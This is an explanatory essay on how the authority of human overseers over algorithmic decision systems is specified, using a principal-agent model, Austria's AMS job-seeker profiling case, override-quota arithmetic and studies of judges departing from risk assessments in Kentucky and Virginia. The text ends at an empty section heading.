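# Specifying the role and authority of a human decision maker over an algorithmic decision system

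## Who sets the aims and who decides the case

An algorithmic decision system is an algorithm together with the people and rules that turn its outputs into decisions about individuals. Public bodies and companies use such systems for loan applications, college admissions, refugee resettlement, child welfare and support for the unemployed. Often the algorithm only proposes a decision, and a human overseer reviews each proposal and can approve, change or stop it. Organisations and regulators tend to rely on the overseer to catch the algorithm's mistakes and to answer for the result.

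The strategic decision maker is the person or body that sets the aims and values of the system and chooses the algorithm, with designers acting on its behalf. The overseer decides individual cases, but it often stays vague what the overseer may decide and for what purpose. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, insist that somebody has to assign people to the oversight role, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Yet they write that what the oversight should consist of is "typically unspecified". Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, complain that much of the research literature never makes clear whether the human has the power to change the outcome.

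A role specification is a written statement of the overseer's purpose, limits, duties, resources and decision rights, and of the grounds on which they may depart from the algorithm. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a particular question.

### One case, step by step

Tschiatschek and colleagues offer a simple model of how the two parties' decisions interact. Their example is an employment service deciding whether to give a job seeker help such as a training course.

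The case begins with the person's state, S, which is everything true of them at that moment. The algorithm gets only part of it, the observed features X, such as age, education and previous jobs. It doesn't get the rest, H, either because nobody recorded it or because the law forbids its use. The algorithm uses X to compute a prediction P, for instance the probability that this person will find work within three months. It then uses P to derive a recommendation, T̃, such as a place on a course. The overseer, whom the Vienna group calls the "practical decision-maker", looks at the prediction and the recommendation, adds whatever they know from H, and makes the applied decision, T. T and S together produce the outcome, which is the person's state at the next point in time. If T differs from T̃, the overseer has overridden the recommendation.

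The part of H that the overseer knows is their private information, and it is the best reason for having an overseer. A caseworker who meets the job seeker can learn things that aren't in any database, but the meeting can also introduce prejudice. The Vienna group gives the example of the job seeker's appearance, which could provide useful information or just trigger a bias, and the caseworker may not notice which is happening.

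The strategic decision maker never touches any of these steps directly. It acts earlier, by picking one algorithm A out of those available, and the model represents the choice as a search for the highest value of

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A).

Here g is the main objective, such as getting as many people as possible into work. Each ρ is a statistic of society that the strategic decision maker cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each weight w is how much that statistic matters relative to the others. "Values" in this model therefore include only things one can count in a population, which leaves out whether a caseworker treated somebody with respect.

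Tschiatschek and colleagues concede that few real organisations have such a formula, and suggest interviewing the people in charge about their aims to work towards an approximate version. They also leave out outside shocks, such as a change in the law on care duties. The formula is still useful because it separates F, the score given to an algorithm, from T, which the overseer chooses and which affects the job seeker. A strategic decision maker who compares algorithms only by their recommendations learns what would happen if nobody ever overrode them. The group uses formal results and experiments to examine how far this can be from what happens when overseers can intervene.

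Economists call this kind of relationship a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company's owners, gives a task to an agent, such as its manager, who knows things the principal does not and may have different priorities. In an algorithmic decision system, the strategic decision maker is the principal and the overseer is the agent, but the principal also, unusually, gives the agent a recommendation for every case. The problem predates algorithms, and Tschiatschek and colleagues point to a literature on front-line officials whose daily practice departs from policy, including Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy*.

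An agent may depart from the principal's aims without meaning to, because each knows things the other doesn't. The caseworker has seen the applicant but may not know that the service wants to encourage certain groups to train. Even a caseworker who judges people perfectly will then give the courses to the wrong ones from the principal's point of view. In a small organisation, the same person may fill both roles, which largely removes the conflict of intent.

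### The Austrian employment service

Austria came close to running a system of this kind nationwide. Its public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing one in 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's high administrative court, lists the system's inputs: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, regional labour market and how long the person had been registered with the service. The system did not use motivation, capacity for self-help, addiction, debts or housing. In the model's terms, the first list is X and the second belongs to H, and an adviser could well learn about a job seeker's debts in conversation.

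*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a study by researchers in Vienna and Michigan, reconstructs the system's design from technical and policy documents available before the planned launch. The contractor, Synthesis GmbH, used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate two probabilities for each job seeker: that they would hold unsubsidised work for at least 90 days in the next seven months, and that they would do so for at least 180 days in the next two years. The system used these estimates to sort people into three groups.

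| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high chances | 66% or more on the seven-month question | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| B, middling chances | Everyone else | The bulk of the money for training and similar programmes |
| C, low chances | 25% or less on the two-year question | Fewer AMS measures, with supervision by an outside institution |

The AMS defended this distribution by its experience that expensive programmes did little for the hiring chances of groups A and C.

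Setting those numbers involved a good deal of policy. The AMS chose the time spans, and the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of clarity about how and why it chose them. Synthesis first presented the cut-offs as the result of a technical procedure that maximised the combined rate of correct predictions for people who later found work and people who did not. The AMS later stated that it had deliberately set them so that errors would fall mainly in group B, where people given the wrong label would not lose support. Setting the cut-offs this way determines whom the system may harm by mistake, and that decision belongs to the strategic decision maker.

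Who set the system's aims is less clear in practice than in the model. The AMS commissioned the system, but under pressure from the Court of Auditors and the government to become more efficient. At first the goal was to serve a growing number of job seekers on a stagnant budget; later the ministry responsible for labour wrote of savings on staff and resources. An adviser who wanted to follow the system's aims would have had to choose among these.

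Formally, advisers made the final decision. Under a federal guideline, they were to discuss the calculated chances with the job seeker, record any disagreement and then decide for themselves. Synthesis described the score as a "second opinion", and the president of the AMS expected advisers to correct the system's weaknesses and consider soft skills, which the model could not capture. But one argument for the software was that advisers' own estimates had turned out more pessimistic than its calculations. The system was therefore partly meant to correct the same advisers who were supposed to correct it. This can make sense because the two can err in different ways, but it gives an adviser who disagrees with a score very little guidance on what to do next. Advisers were also supposed to work faster with the system while explaining the classification, and any departure from it, to each client.

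The order of events may explain some of this. Synthesis's first concept paper did not cover how advisers would use the scores in daily work. A second paper addressed the question only after outside bodies had started asking about it.

The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers, but held that those guidelines did not bind the AMS and that some decisions might in practice rest on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, relying on what the guidelines prescribed. It treated the worry that hurried advisers would routinely adopt the score as a separate question outside the case. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled that judgment in December 2023. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS.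 According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), it did so because advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the algorithm.

The AMS won in court too late to save the tool. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, states that the AMS had to delete everything in the autumn of 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival. Eurofound writes that the ruling supports the tool's "continued use", but the tool is no longer in use.

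The dispute depends on the difference between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, effective control over what gets decided. The 2025 judgment confirms that the Austrian advisers had formal authority. Nobody can now find out whether they would also have had real authority, with short appointments and a score on the screen, because compulsory use never began.

### A fictional office

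The Austrian system left no long record of decisions to count, so the worked examples from here on use a hypothetical office. Each month it decides which of 10,000 job seekers get a training course. Of these, 500 belong to a disadvantaged group and 9,500 do not. The director, who is the strategic decision maker, wants the courses to help as many people as possible into work and wants both groups to receive them at the same rate. The algorithm recommends a course for 40% of each group, or 200 people in the disadvantaged group and 3,800 in the other, for a total of 4,000.

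Twenty caseworkers make the final decisions in an approval role, which means nothing takes effect until they act. In an intervention role, the system would go ahead unless they stepped in. If they share the work evenly, each handles 500 cases a month, about 25 of them from the disadvantaged group. The algorithm recommends a course for about ten of those 25.

Under European Union law, the office would be a deployer, a body that uses a system under its own authority. A company that developed the algorithm and sold it to the office would be the provider. Neither term specifies who inside the office is responsible for which decision.

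The director's aims are the system's intended values, meaning the outcomes and group rates that the strategic decision maker set out to achieve. The realised values are the ones that the applied decisions produce. Suppose that at the end of a month 170 people in the disadvantaged group have received a course, a rate of 34%, while the other group is still at 40%. Some caseworkers may have thought that certain applicants would drop out, and they may have been right about a few of them. Neither the director nor any caseworker decided that the disadvantaged group should get fewer courses. The rate still changed because it depends entirely on individual decisions, and each caseworker saw only a small share of them.

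This is value drift, meaning that the realised values have departed from the intended ones without a decision by anyone who has the right to change them. Whether a change counts as drift depends on who had the right to decide, not on whether the result is worse. Suppose instead that the caseworkers notice that the courses do more for people in the disadvantaged group, and give 250 courses to that group, a rate of 50%. More people find work. Many readers would prefer this to what the director asked for, and they may well be right, but it is still drift. If the director then looks at the figures and adopts the new rate as the office's policy, the drift ends, even though the outcome of every case stays the same. A director who has the power to cut the disadvantaged group's rate to 30%, and openly does so, may be making a bad decision, possibly an unlawful one, but the values have not drifted.

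Tschiatschek and colleagues hold that the strategic decision maker alone should have power over long-term goals, though they also describe their set-up as top-down and technocratic and note its tension with democratic choice. The definition used here does not require that exclusive power. A statute, a court or a professional code can give caseworkers their own right to weigh certain things, and a change in the group rates that comes from their using that right as intended is not drift. An organisation can tell such a change from drift only if it has settled beforehand which questions are for the caseworkers to decide.

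## How an unclear role changes the values a system realises

In the model of Tschiatschek and colleagues, the strategic decision maker scores each algorithm with the formula F. For the job-seeker office, the main objective g could be the number of people who find work, and the only social statistic ρ could be the gap in percentage points between the two groups' course rates. The director wants a small gap, so its weight is negative. With a weight of −20, narrowing the gap by one point is worth as much to the director as getting 20 more people into work. F need not be a plain sum, so a director could, for example, ignore gaps of less than two points and penalise larger ones heavily.

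The director can apply F to the recommendations or to the final decisions. The applied policy, π, links people's characteristics to what they finally get, and F(π) is the office's actual score. How far F(π) can differ from the recommendations' score depends on what the overseers are allowed to do.

### Overseers without limits

The Vienna group first observes, and calls it straightforward, that the strategic decision maker has no control over the realised values if nothing constrains the overseers. Overseers who can change the decision in every case can produce any π, whichever algorithm made the recommendations. This concerns what overseers could do. A director whose caseworkers usually follow the algorithm still has plenty of influence, but no guarantee of keeping it. The same is true in any office whose only rule is that caseworkers make the final decision.

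Legislatures have long had the same problem with government agencies. Elected officials delegate much policy-making to unelected ones and have limited means of watching them. The agency may then not do what the politicians wanted, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) treat this as a principal-agent problem and discuss two sorts of remedy. One is to monitor officials and reward or punish them. The other is to set administrative procedures, which are rules about how an agency must reach its decisions. A role specification is a remedy of the second sort.

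Procedures do not always have the effect that this theory predicts. Neal D. Woods, in *Regulation and Governance*, analysed a survey of US state administrators about three common requirements: cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and economic impact analysis. Administrators whose agencies had to carry out these analyses thought elected politicians had less influence on the content of rules, especially where cost-benefit analysis was required. This is a correlation with administrators' impressions, so it can't show that the procedures reduced politicians' influence, but it is a reason to check whether a written role has its intended effect.

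The comparison with agencies also has limits. An agency usually drifts by adopting a rule, which a legislator can read and object to, whereas caseworkers can drift through thousands of separate decisions that each look reasonable. The older theory is mostly about officials who want something different from their principals, but caseworkers can shift the group rates even if they share all the director's aims.

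### Overseers who may change a few cases

Letting overseers change only a small share of cases does not always solve the problem. The Vienna group's second observation is that a strategic decision maker who ignores the overseers can still choose the wrong algorithm. The group proves this with an example.

Suppose the director only wants to identify correctly the people who won't find a job without training, so that F is accuracy. Algorithm A is right in 80% of cases and algorithm B in 78%, and caseworkers may change at most 5% of cases. When A is wrong, the caseworkers have no extra information that would reveal the mistake, so accuracy stays at 80%. B makes many mistakes that caseworkers discover by talking to the person, perhaps because B doesn't take debts into account. They correct mistakes in the full 5% of cases, which raises accuracy to 83%. A director who picked A because 80% is higher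 than 78% would therefore have chosen the wrong algorithm. In an office with 10,000 cases a month, that would mean 300 fewer correct decisions each month.

This example proves only that such a case can exist. It also depends on very good caseworkers, who find 500 of B's 2,200 mistakes and never overturn a correct decision. If the decision is yes or no, each right override corrects a mistake and each wrong one adds a mistake. With 500 overrides, B matches A only if 350 are right, a success rate of 70%. Below that rate, A is the better choice. The example contains no social statistics, so it shows how a director can lose accuracy but does not yet show any effect on groups.

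Other researchers have reported similar results. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) describes people who accept some recommendations and check others. A less accurate classifier can then be more useful to the team if more of its correct answers are ones that people accept without checking. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people lose trust in an algorithm that contradicts them when they feel sure. They therefore combine two models, one that agrees with people where they are confident and one that helps them where they are not. Each is less accurate alone than a standard model, but together they raised the accuracy of the final decisions by up to 9%. The calculation used real data on people's accuracy and confidence, but relied on a formula to model how people respond to advice. One drawback is that the first model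 learns to agree with people even where they are wrong.

If its designers ignore the overseers, a system can even do worse than the office did before it had an algorithm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show this for decisions made in sequence, such as a course of medical treatment. In their example, the algorithm recommends a new treatment that gives a slightly better result if the doctor also follows its advice at the next step. A doctor who starts the new treatment and then returns to the old practice does serious harm. In one version, the old practice scores 0.50 and perfect obedience to the algorithm scores 0.55. A doctor who follows the advice at each step with a probability of 90% scores about 0.46, and one who follows it half the time scores about 0.28. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any level of partial adherence.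 This too is a result about what can happen, and it depends on partly followed advice being dangerous, which may not be the case for one-off decisions about a training course.

### Choosing an algorithm for the worst case

A director rarely knows in advance what the overseers will do. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that a cautious director could choose the algorithm with the best worst case:

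max over a of [ min over π in Π(a) of F(π) ].

Here a is any one of the available algorithms, and Π(a) is the set of applied policies that overseers could produce if the office used a. For each algorithm, the director finds the most damaging policy in that set, which is the one with the lowest score, and then picks the algorithm for which this lowest score is highest.

The rule offers protection, but it does not correct the mistake in the example above, because it considers only the worst case and does not account for what good overseers know. If caseworkers may change any 5% of cases, at worst they will make 5 correct decisions in every 100 wrong. That leaves A at 75% and B at 73%, so the cautious director picks A, just like the director who forgot about the caseworkers, and misses the 83% that B could have reached.

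Choosing an algorithm by its lowest score also requires a defined role for the overseers. If they may do anything, they can produce every possible policy with every algorithm. The set of policies they can produce, Π(a), is then the same for every algorithm, and so is the lowest score, so the director has no basis for choosing. Limits on the role make the set smaller and raise the lowest score, though they may also rule out some overrides that would have helped. A director who writes down the role is in effect choosing Π, and this choice can matter more than the two-point difference between A and B.

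Worst-case reasoning is especially useful for fairness, because a fair recommendation does not guarantee a fair decision. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) makes this point and adds that an algorithm with unfair output does not necessarily make decisions worse than they were without it. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Ge, Bastani and Bastani look for "compliance-robustly fair" algorithms, which cannot leave two groups further apart than the humans alone would have left them, however the overseer follows or ignores them. They assume that for each type of person the overseer either adopts the algorithm's decision or makes the one they would have made alone. Their main measure of the gap covers only people who ought to get a positive decision, such as borrowers who would repay a loan.

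Suppose that caseworkers without an algorithm give courses to 30% of the suitable people in the disadvantaged group and 50% of those in the other, a gap of 20 points. An algorithm that recommends 60% for both looks perfectly fair. But if caseworkers follow it only for the better-off group, the result is 30% against 60%, and the gap has grown to 30 points. An algorithm that recommends 40% for both is safe, because no mixture of its advice and the old habits gives a gap above 20. In general, the algorithm has to meet three conditions:

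- For every type of person, it recommends at least as much for the disadvantaged group as the humans would have given.
- For every type of person, it recommends at most as much for the other group as the humans would have given.
- Its own overall gap is no larger than theirs.

This protection prevents the algorithm from recommending more for the better-off group, even where the humans wrongly turn people away. If the humans are already perfectly fair, only an algorithm that copies them exactly meets the conditions. Ge and colleagues also prove that in some settings, no algorithm can be fair by itself, robust in this sense and at least as accurate as the humans.

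A test of the idea used criminal sentencing records from Virginia to estimate how each of 170 judges decided alone and when each followed a risk score. With the most accurate algorithm, the simulated decisions became less fair for 54% of the judges. An algorithm designed to be fair by itself improved fairness on average but worsened it for 14% of them. The robust version reduced fairness for only 2 judges, by negligible amounts. The simulation assumes that judges would follow each algorithm in the same pattern as they followed the real risk score, which may not be true. The robust version's guarantee doesn't need that assumption, but it does need a good estimate of how each judge decides without help.

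### What a small quota allows

A cap on overrides limits overseers to small changes in the system's values as measured by the overall rate, but the change can be large for a small group.

Suppose an office decides N cases and overseers may override a share e of them, so eN in total. A group with population share p has pN members. If every override falls on that group and goes in the same direction, the decision changes for eN of its pN members, and the group's rate moves by

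eN / pN = e / p.

No use of the quota can move the rate further than this. The shift also can't take the rate below zero or above 100%.

In the fictional office, the disadvantaged group has 500 members among 10,000 job seekers, so p is 5%. With a quota of 1%, caseworkers may change 100 cases a month. If they use the whole quota on this group, it allows a shift of e/p, or 20 percentage points. If they use it all on the other group, which has 95% of the cases, it allows a shift of only about one point.

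| Use of the 100 overrides | Disadvantaged group | Other group | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 200 of 500 (40%) | 3,800 of 9,500 (40%) | 40% |
| 100 courses withdrawn, in proportion from both groups | 195 (39%) | 3,705 (39%) | 39% |
| 100 courses withdrawn, all from the disadvantaged group | 100 (20%) | 3,800 (40%) | 39% |
| 50 withdrawn from the disadvantaged group, 50 added in the other | 150 (30%) | 3,850 (40.5%) | 40% |

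In the third row, the disadvantaged group has lost half of its courses, while the overall rate has fallen from 40% to 39%. The second row has the same overall rate and no gap between the groups, so a director who sees only the overall rate can't distinguish the two cases. In the last row, the overall rate has not changed, so nobody looking at it alone would think anything had happened.

The individual caseworkers would not stand out either. A hundred withdrawals among 20 caseworkers is five each out of 500 cases a month, which keeps every caseworker within the 1% limit. But each caseworker has about ten job seekers from the disadvantaged group with a recommendation for a course, and withdraws half of those recommendations.

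A smaller quota does not solve this. To keep the group's rate within two points of the target, the office would need a quota of 0.1% (2% of 5%), which gives 20 caseworkers ten overrides a month between them. The average caseworker could then act on private information once every two months. A quota low enough to protect a small group makes the overseers nearly useless for everyone else, unless the office sets separate limits for each group.

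The bound describes the worst that can happen within the quota and does not predict what caseworkers will do. Studies of real overseers are needed to find out whether overrides concentrate on particular groups. But the bound does show that limiting overrides to 1% of cases does not resolve concerns about a group that makes up 5% of them.

A quota can also make a person's chance of an override depend on when their case arrives, whatever group they belong to. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a quota as a budget of K overrides that a caseworker can use over T periods. In each period, the caseworker learns how much good an override would do and decides whether to use one. The best strategy is to set a threshold and override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. With one override and two periods left, that value is the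 expected gain in the last period. If half of all cases offer no gain and the others offer an average of 10, the expected gain is 5. A case with a gain of 4 should then be refused an override in the first of the two periods, but granted one in the last if the override is still available.

The threshold also depends on how many overrides are left, so the same person can get different treatment in different weeks even from a caseworker who follows the best strategy. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the chance of an override at each point depends only on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their overall size. In their examples, caseworkers tend to save their overrides when a few cases offer very large gains, and to use them more evenly when most gains are similar. Their records from homelessness services in St. Louis show more departures from the usual placement on Mondays, but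 staffing and intake could also explain this, and those caseworkers had no formal quota.

The model's assumptions also show how easily an override can change a system's values. By default, the service goes to the household in greatest need, but an override gives it to the household that would benefit most. Pokharel and colleagues count the difference as a gain in welfare, and it may well be one. But if the strategic decision maker chose need as the criterion and never gave caseworkers the right to replace it with benefit, every such override adds to value drift. The caseworker and the director could agree on every fact about both households and still disagree about which should get the service.

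### The housing experiments

Tschiatschek and colleagues also tried to measure how far overseers can shift a system's values. They could not find suitable employment data, so they used a well-known set of 506 housing records from Boston, with 13 features each. The task was to predict whether a home's value was above or below the median. The proportion of Black residents in the town and the property tax rate stood in for socially sensitive features.

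Their algorithm was a logistic regression trained to maximise

(how well it predicts the data) − w₁ρ₁ − w₂ρ₂.

Each ρ measures how far the homes that the model classes as high-value differ from the average home on one of the sensitive features. It is close to zero when the classification is unrelated to that feature on average. A smaller ρ is therefore better, which explains the minus signs. The strategic decision maker's weights were 0.5 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second.

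In one experiment, the group looked for other weights that would have led to almost the same classifications, allowing differences in 1% of cases, or about five homes. A wide range of weights met this condition. The group concludes that an overseer who can change 1% of decisions can "blur" the strategic decision maker's intent, since the final result could equally have come from quite different values. A more reassuring interpretation is that the choice of weights made little difference for these data, so an overseer with other priorities might do little harm. To decide between the two interpretations, one would have to check which five homes were classified differently and how this affected ρ.

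Another experiment gives more reason to doubt that expertise will keep an overseer in line with the system's aims. To imitate an expert who decides in line with past outcomes, the group corrected a growing number of the model's recommendations, chosen at random, to match the true label in the data. Averaged over 1,000 runs, both social statistics got worse as the number of corrections increased, which the group attributes to bias in the data. The designers had trained the model to depart from the historical pattern for the sake of fairness, and each correction restored part of that pattern. The results also varied widely between runs with the same number of corrections, so the number of overrides alone is a poor guide to their effect on values. A caseworker who "corrects" a recommendation because people like this applicant have rarely finished the course could undo the director's policy in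 the same way, even if the caseworker is always right about past outcomes.

The last experiment concerned several overseers who each see only part of the population. The researchers split the records in two by the first sensitive feature and compared three strategies on data the model had not seen. In the global strategy, one set of decisions was chosen across all the records to pursue the strategic decision maker's aims. In local correction, overseers changed some decisions in their own part to match the true labels. In local optimisation, overseers knew the aims and pursued them as well as they could within their own part.

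| Strategy | ρ for first feature (lower is better) | ρ for second feature (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Local correction | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Local optimisation | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. In the table, local optimisation did better than the global strategy on the first feature and on accuracy, and worse only on the second feature. With the weights of 0.5 and 0.25 from the earlier experiments, its total penalty is about 3.9, against 4.2 for the global strategy. These results seem to conflict with Tschiatschek and colleagues' description of the global strategy as the best trade-off between the aims.

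Little can be concluded from that either. The largest difference from the global strategy is 1.34, for local correction on the first feature, and the combined standard error is about 0.8 if the results are treated as independent. None of the other differences is any clearer. The global strategy was also right only 45% of the time, while a coin toss would be right about half the time because the cut-off was the median. An organisation would have no reason to use such an algorithm, so its overseers would have little of value to lose.

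All the overseers in these experiments were simulated, either as a second classifier or as a rule for correcting labels. The experiments therefore left out people reviewing cases, working under time pressure or learning something in an interview. They also covered only one time step, although the strategic decision maker in the model cares about how society changes. Tschiatschek and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a machine learning workshop in July 2024. It is useful as a demonstration of what to look for, but it is not evidence of how large value drift is in any real office.

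Simple arithmetic proves the argument about local overseers without the table. Suppose the fictional office has two districts with 5,000 job seekers each. North has 400 members of the disadvantaged group and gives courses to 30% of its job seekers. South has 100 members of that group and gives courses to 50%. Within each district, both groups receive courses at the same rate, and together the districts hand out the intended 4,000 courses. Yet the disadvantaged group gets 120 courses in North and 50 in South, which is 170 for 500 people, or 34%. The other group gets 3,830 for 9,500 people, or just over 40%. Neither district could find this gap without seeing the other's figures, because its own show equal rates for the two groups.

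## What overseers have done when their discretion was left open

A gap like the one between North and South also appeared in Kentucky, where judges decide whether a defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. Courts give judges a risk assessment, an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but the judge makes the final decision. Courts record the risk factors and the decision in each case, so economists can study many overrides.

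Three studies of American judges are especially useful. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines about 131,000 bail decisions from Kentucky. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) looks at felony sentencing in Virginia. The judges in all three studies had an approval role, but they worked under quite different rules.

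| Study | Period | Recommendations | Rules for the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 2011–2013 | No money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants | Consider the risk level, and give a reason for any departure |
| Angelova and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Release, release with check-ins, or detention | Consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest |
| Stevenson and Doleac | From the early 2000s | An alternative to prison for low-risk nonviolent offenders, and room for longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders | The recommendations form part of the sentencing guidelines, but judges keep final authority |

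Judges sometimes share the role of overseer. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial systems in eight US jurisdictions, and reports that the officers who administer the assessment can also override it. A judge may therefore receive a recommendation that an officer has already changed.

### Overseers who rarely override

Judges in Virginia and Kentucky often departed from the algorithm's recommendations, contrary to the common worry, also raised in the Austrian case, that hurried overseers will simply adopt them. In Virginia, fewer than half of the people whom the assessment recommended for an alternative to prison got one. In Kentucky, judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. Green and Chen cite similar results from Cook County, Illinois, and two California counties in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop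 Decision Making* (2019).

Overrides were much rarer among the pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city, who prepare the report that the judge reads. They may recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval, and they do so in about 8% of cases. In nearly all of these, they recommend detaining someone whom the algorithm would have treated more leniently. If the algorithm makes mistakes in both directions, the officers are correcting almost only the ones that are too lenient. Even an 8% override rate would be enough to change every decision for a group that makes up 5% of cases.

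A low override rate could mean that the algorithm is good or that the overseers have stopped checking it. Researchers can tell which only if the recommendation changes while the information about the case stays the same. A new law in Kentucky came close to creating that situation. Officers there scored each defendant on a checklist from 0 to 24 points and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The judge then decided within a few minutes. Starting on 8 June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate risk. The scoring did not change, and high-risk defendants got no recommendation.

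Albright compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%. Judges already had the risk levels, so the recommendation should have had no effect if it only gave them information.

A second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the line separating moderate from high risk. Before the law, being just below the line raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.1 percentage points, partly because the label "moderate" suggests less risk than "high". After the law, the difference was 13.7 points. The 7.6-point increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation, and it is large relative to the 16% of defendants just above the line who were granted release without money bail.

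The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. This would make the recommendation's effect look larger than it was. To estimate by how much, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The lower label's effect there was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 points after it. The ratio suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 81% of cases. Correcting for this reduces the estimate at the upper line from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

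Albright attributes this effect to the cover a recommendation gives judges. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended releasing them. This would also explain why the recommendation raised the chance of release without money bail by 14 to 15 points even for people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, since judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a label.

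Overseers may even follow a recommendation that is plainly a mistake. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, a much simpler tool. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and the mistakes affected the sentences judges gave. An overseer who overrides often can therefore still follow the algorithm when an override would have been right.

### Overseers whose overrides follow other values

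The Kentucky recommendation was the same for all defendants with the same risk level, but it raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both groups similarly. Afterwards, white defendants at these risk levels were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

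Albright calculates that if every judge had followed the recommendation, the gap across all cases would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants more often had scores in the high range. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges used their discretion.

Most of the gap between white and Black defendants in Albright's figures arose because judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less. Once the calculation allows each judge to have their own response to the law, the difference between the groups shrinks by three quarters and is no longer statistically significant. The Intercept (2020) quoted Stevenson as saying that judges took a moderate score to mean low risk for white defendants and high risk for Black ones. Judging by Albright's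 figures, individual judges making more exceptions for white defendants explains at most a small part of the gap.

As in North and South, a judge could treat Black and white defendants equally and still contribute to the statewide gap. It is unclear why these judges responded less. They may have expected less political cover from the recommendation, or something else about cities may explain it, since the relationship is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county is rural.

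The Kentucky result fits the definition of value drift fairly well. The legislature wanted fewer people to face money bail and recommended the same treatment for everyone below the line. Judges were allowed to depart from this in a particular case by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", on the phone. This did not allow them to set a different rate for each racial group across the state, and no judge ever decided to do that.

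Virginia introduced its risk assessment for nonviolent offenders to keep a large share of the low-risk ones out of jail and prison. Being young raises a defendant's score substantially because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for what they do.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations, and compared this with what they actually did.

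| Effect on young defendants, relative to older ones | Full compliance | What judges did |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | 15 points higher | 4 points higher |
| Length of sentence | 53% longer | 12% longer |

The judges therefore prevented most of the harm that the assessment would have done to young people, but they also gave up some of what the state hoped to gain from it. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Leniency towards young defendants only partly explains the disappointing results, because reoffending is also very hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the available data explained less than 3% of the variation.

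Whether this counts as drift depends on what the judges were entitled to consider. The law allows one objective at the bail stage, but a sentencing judge may pursue several. If one of these is leniency towards people who are less to blame, the judges were entitled to show it. But the term "final authority" does not settle whether a judge may disregard a high score because it results from the defendant's youth, and reasonable people could read the role differently.

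The results for sex offenders were further from what the state intended. For this group, the assessment could only authorise longer sentences, and judges responded to the scores roughly as expected. People just above a cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced the assessment, because shorter sentences for people with low scores more than offset longer ones for people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically if they wanted to be lenient, but this explanation is tentative because there were relatively few cases and they did only a limited analysis of this group.

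Following the recommendations more closely would not necessarily have made Virginia's system fairer. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities changed statewide, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the assessment, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores.

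### Overseers who correct the algorithm

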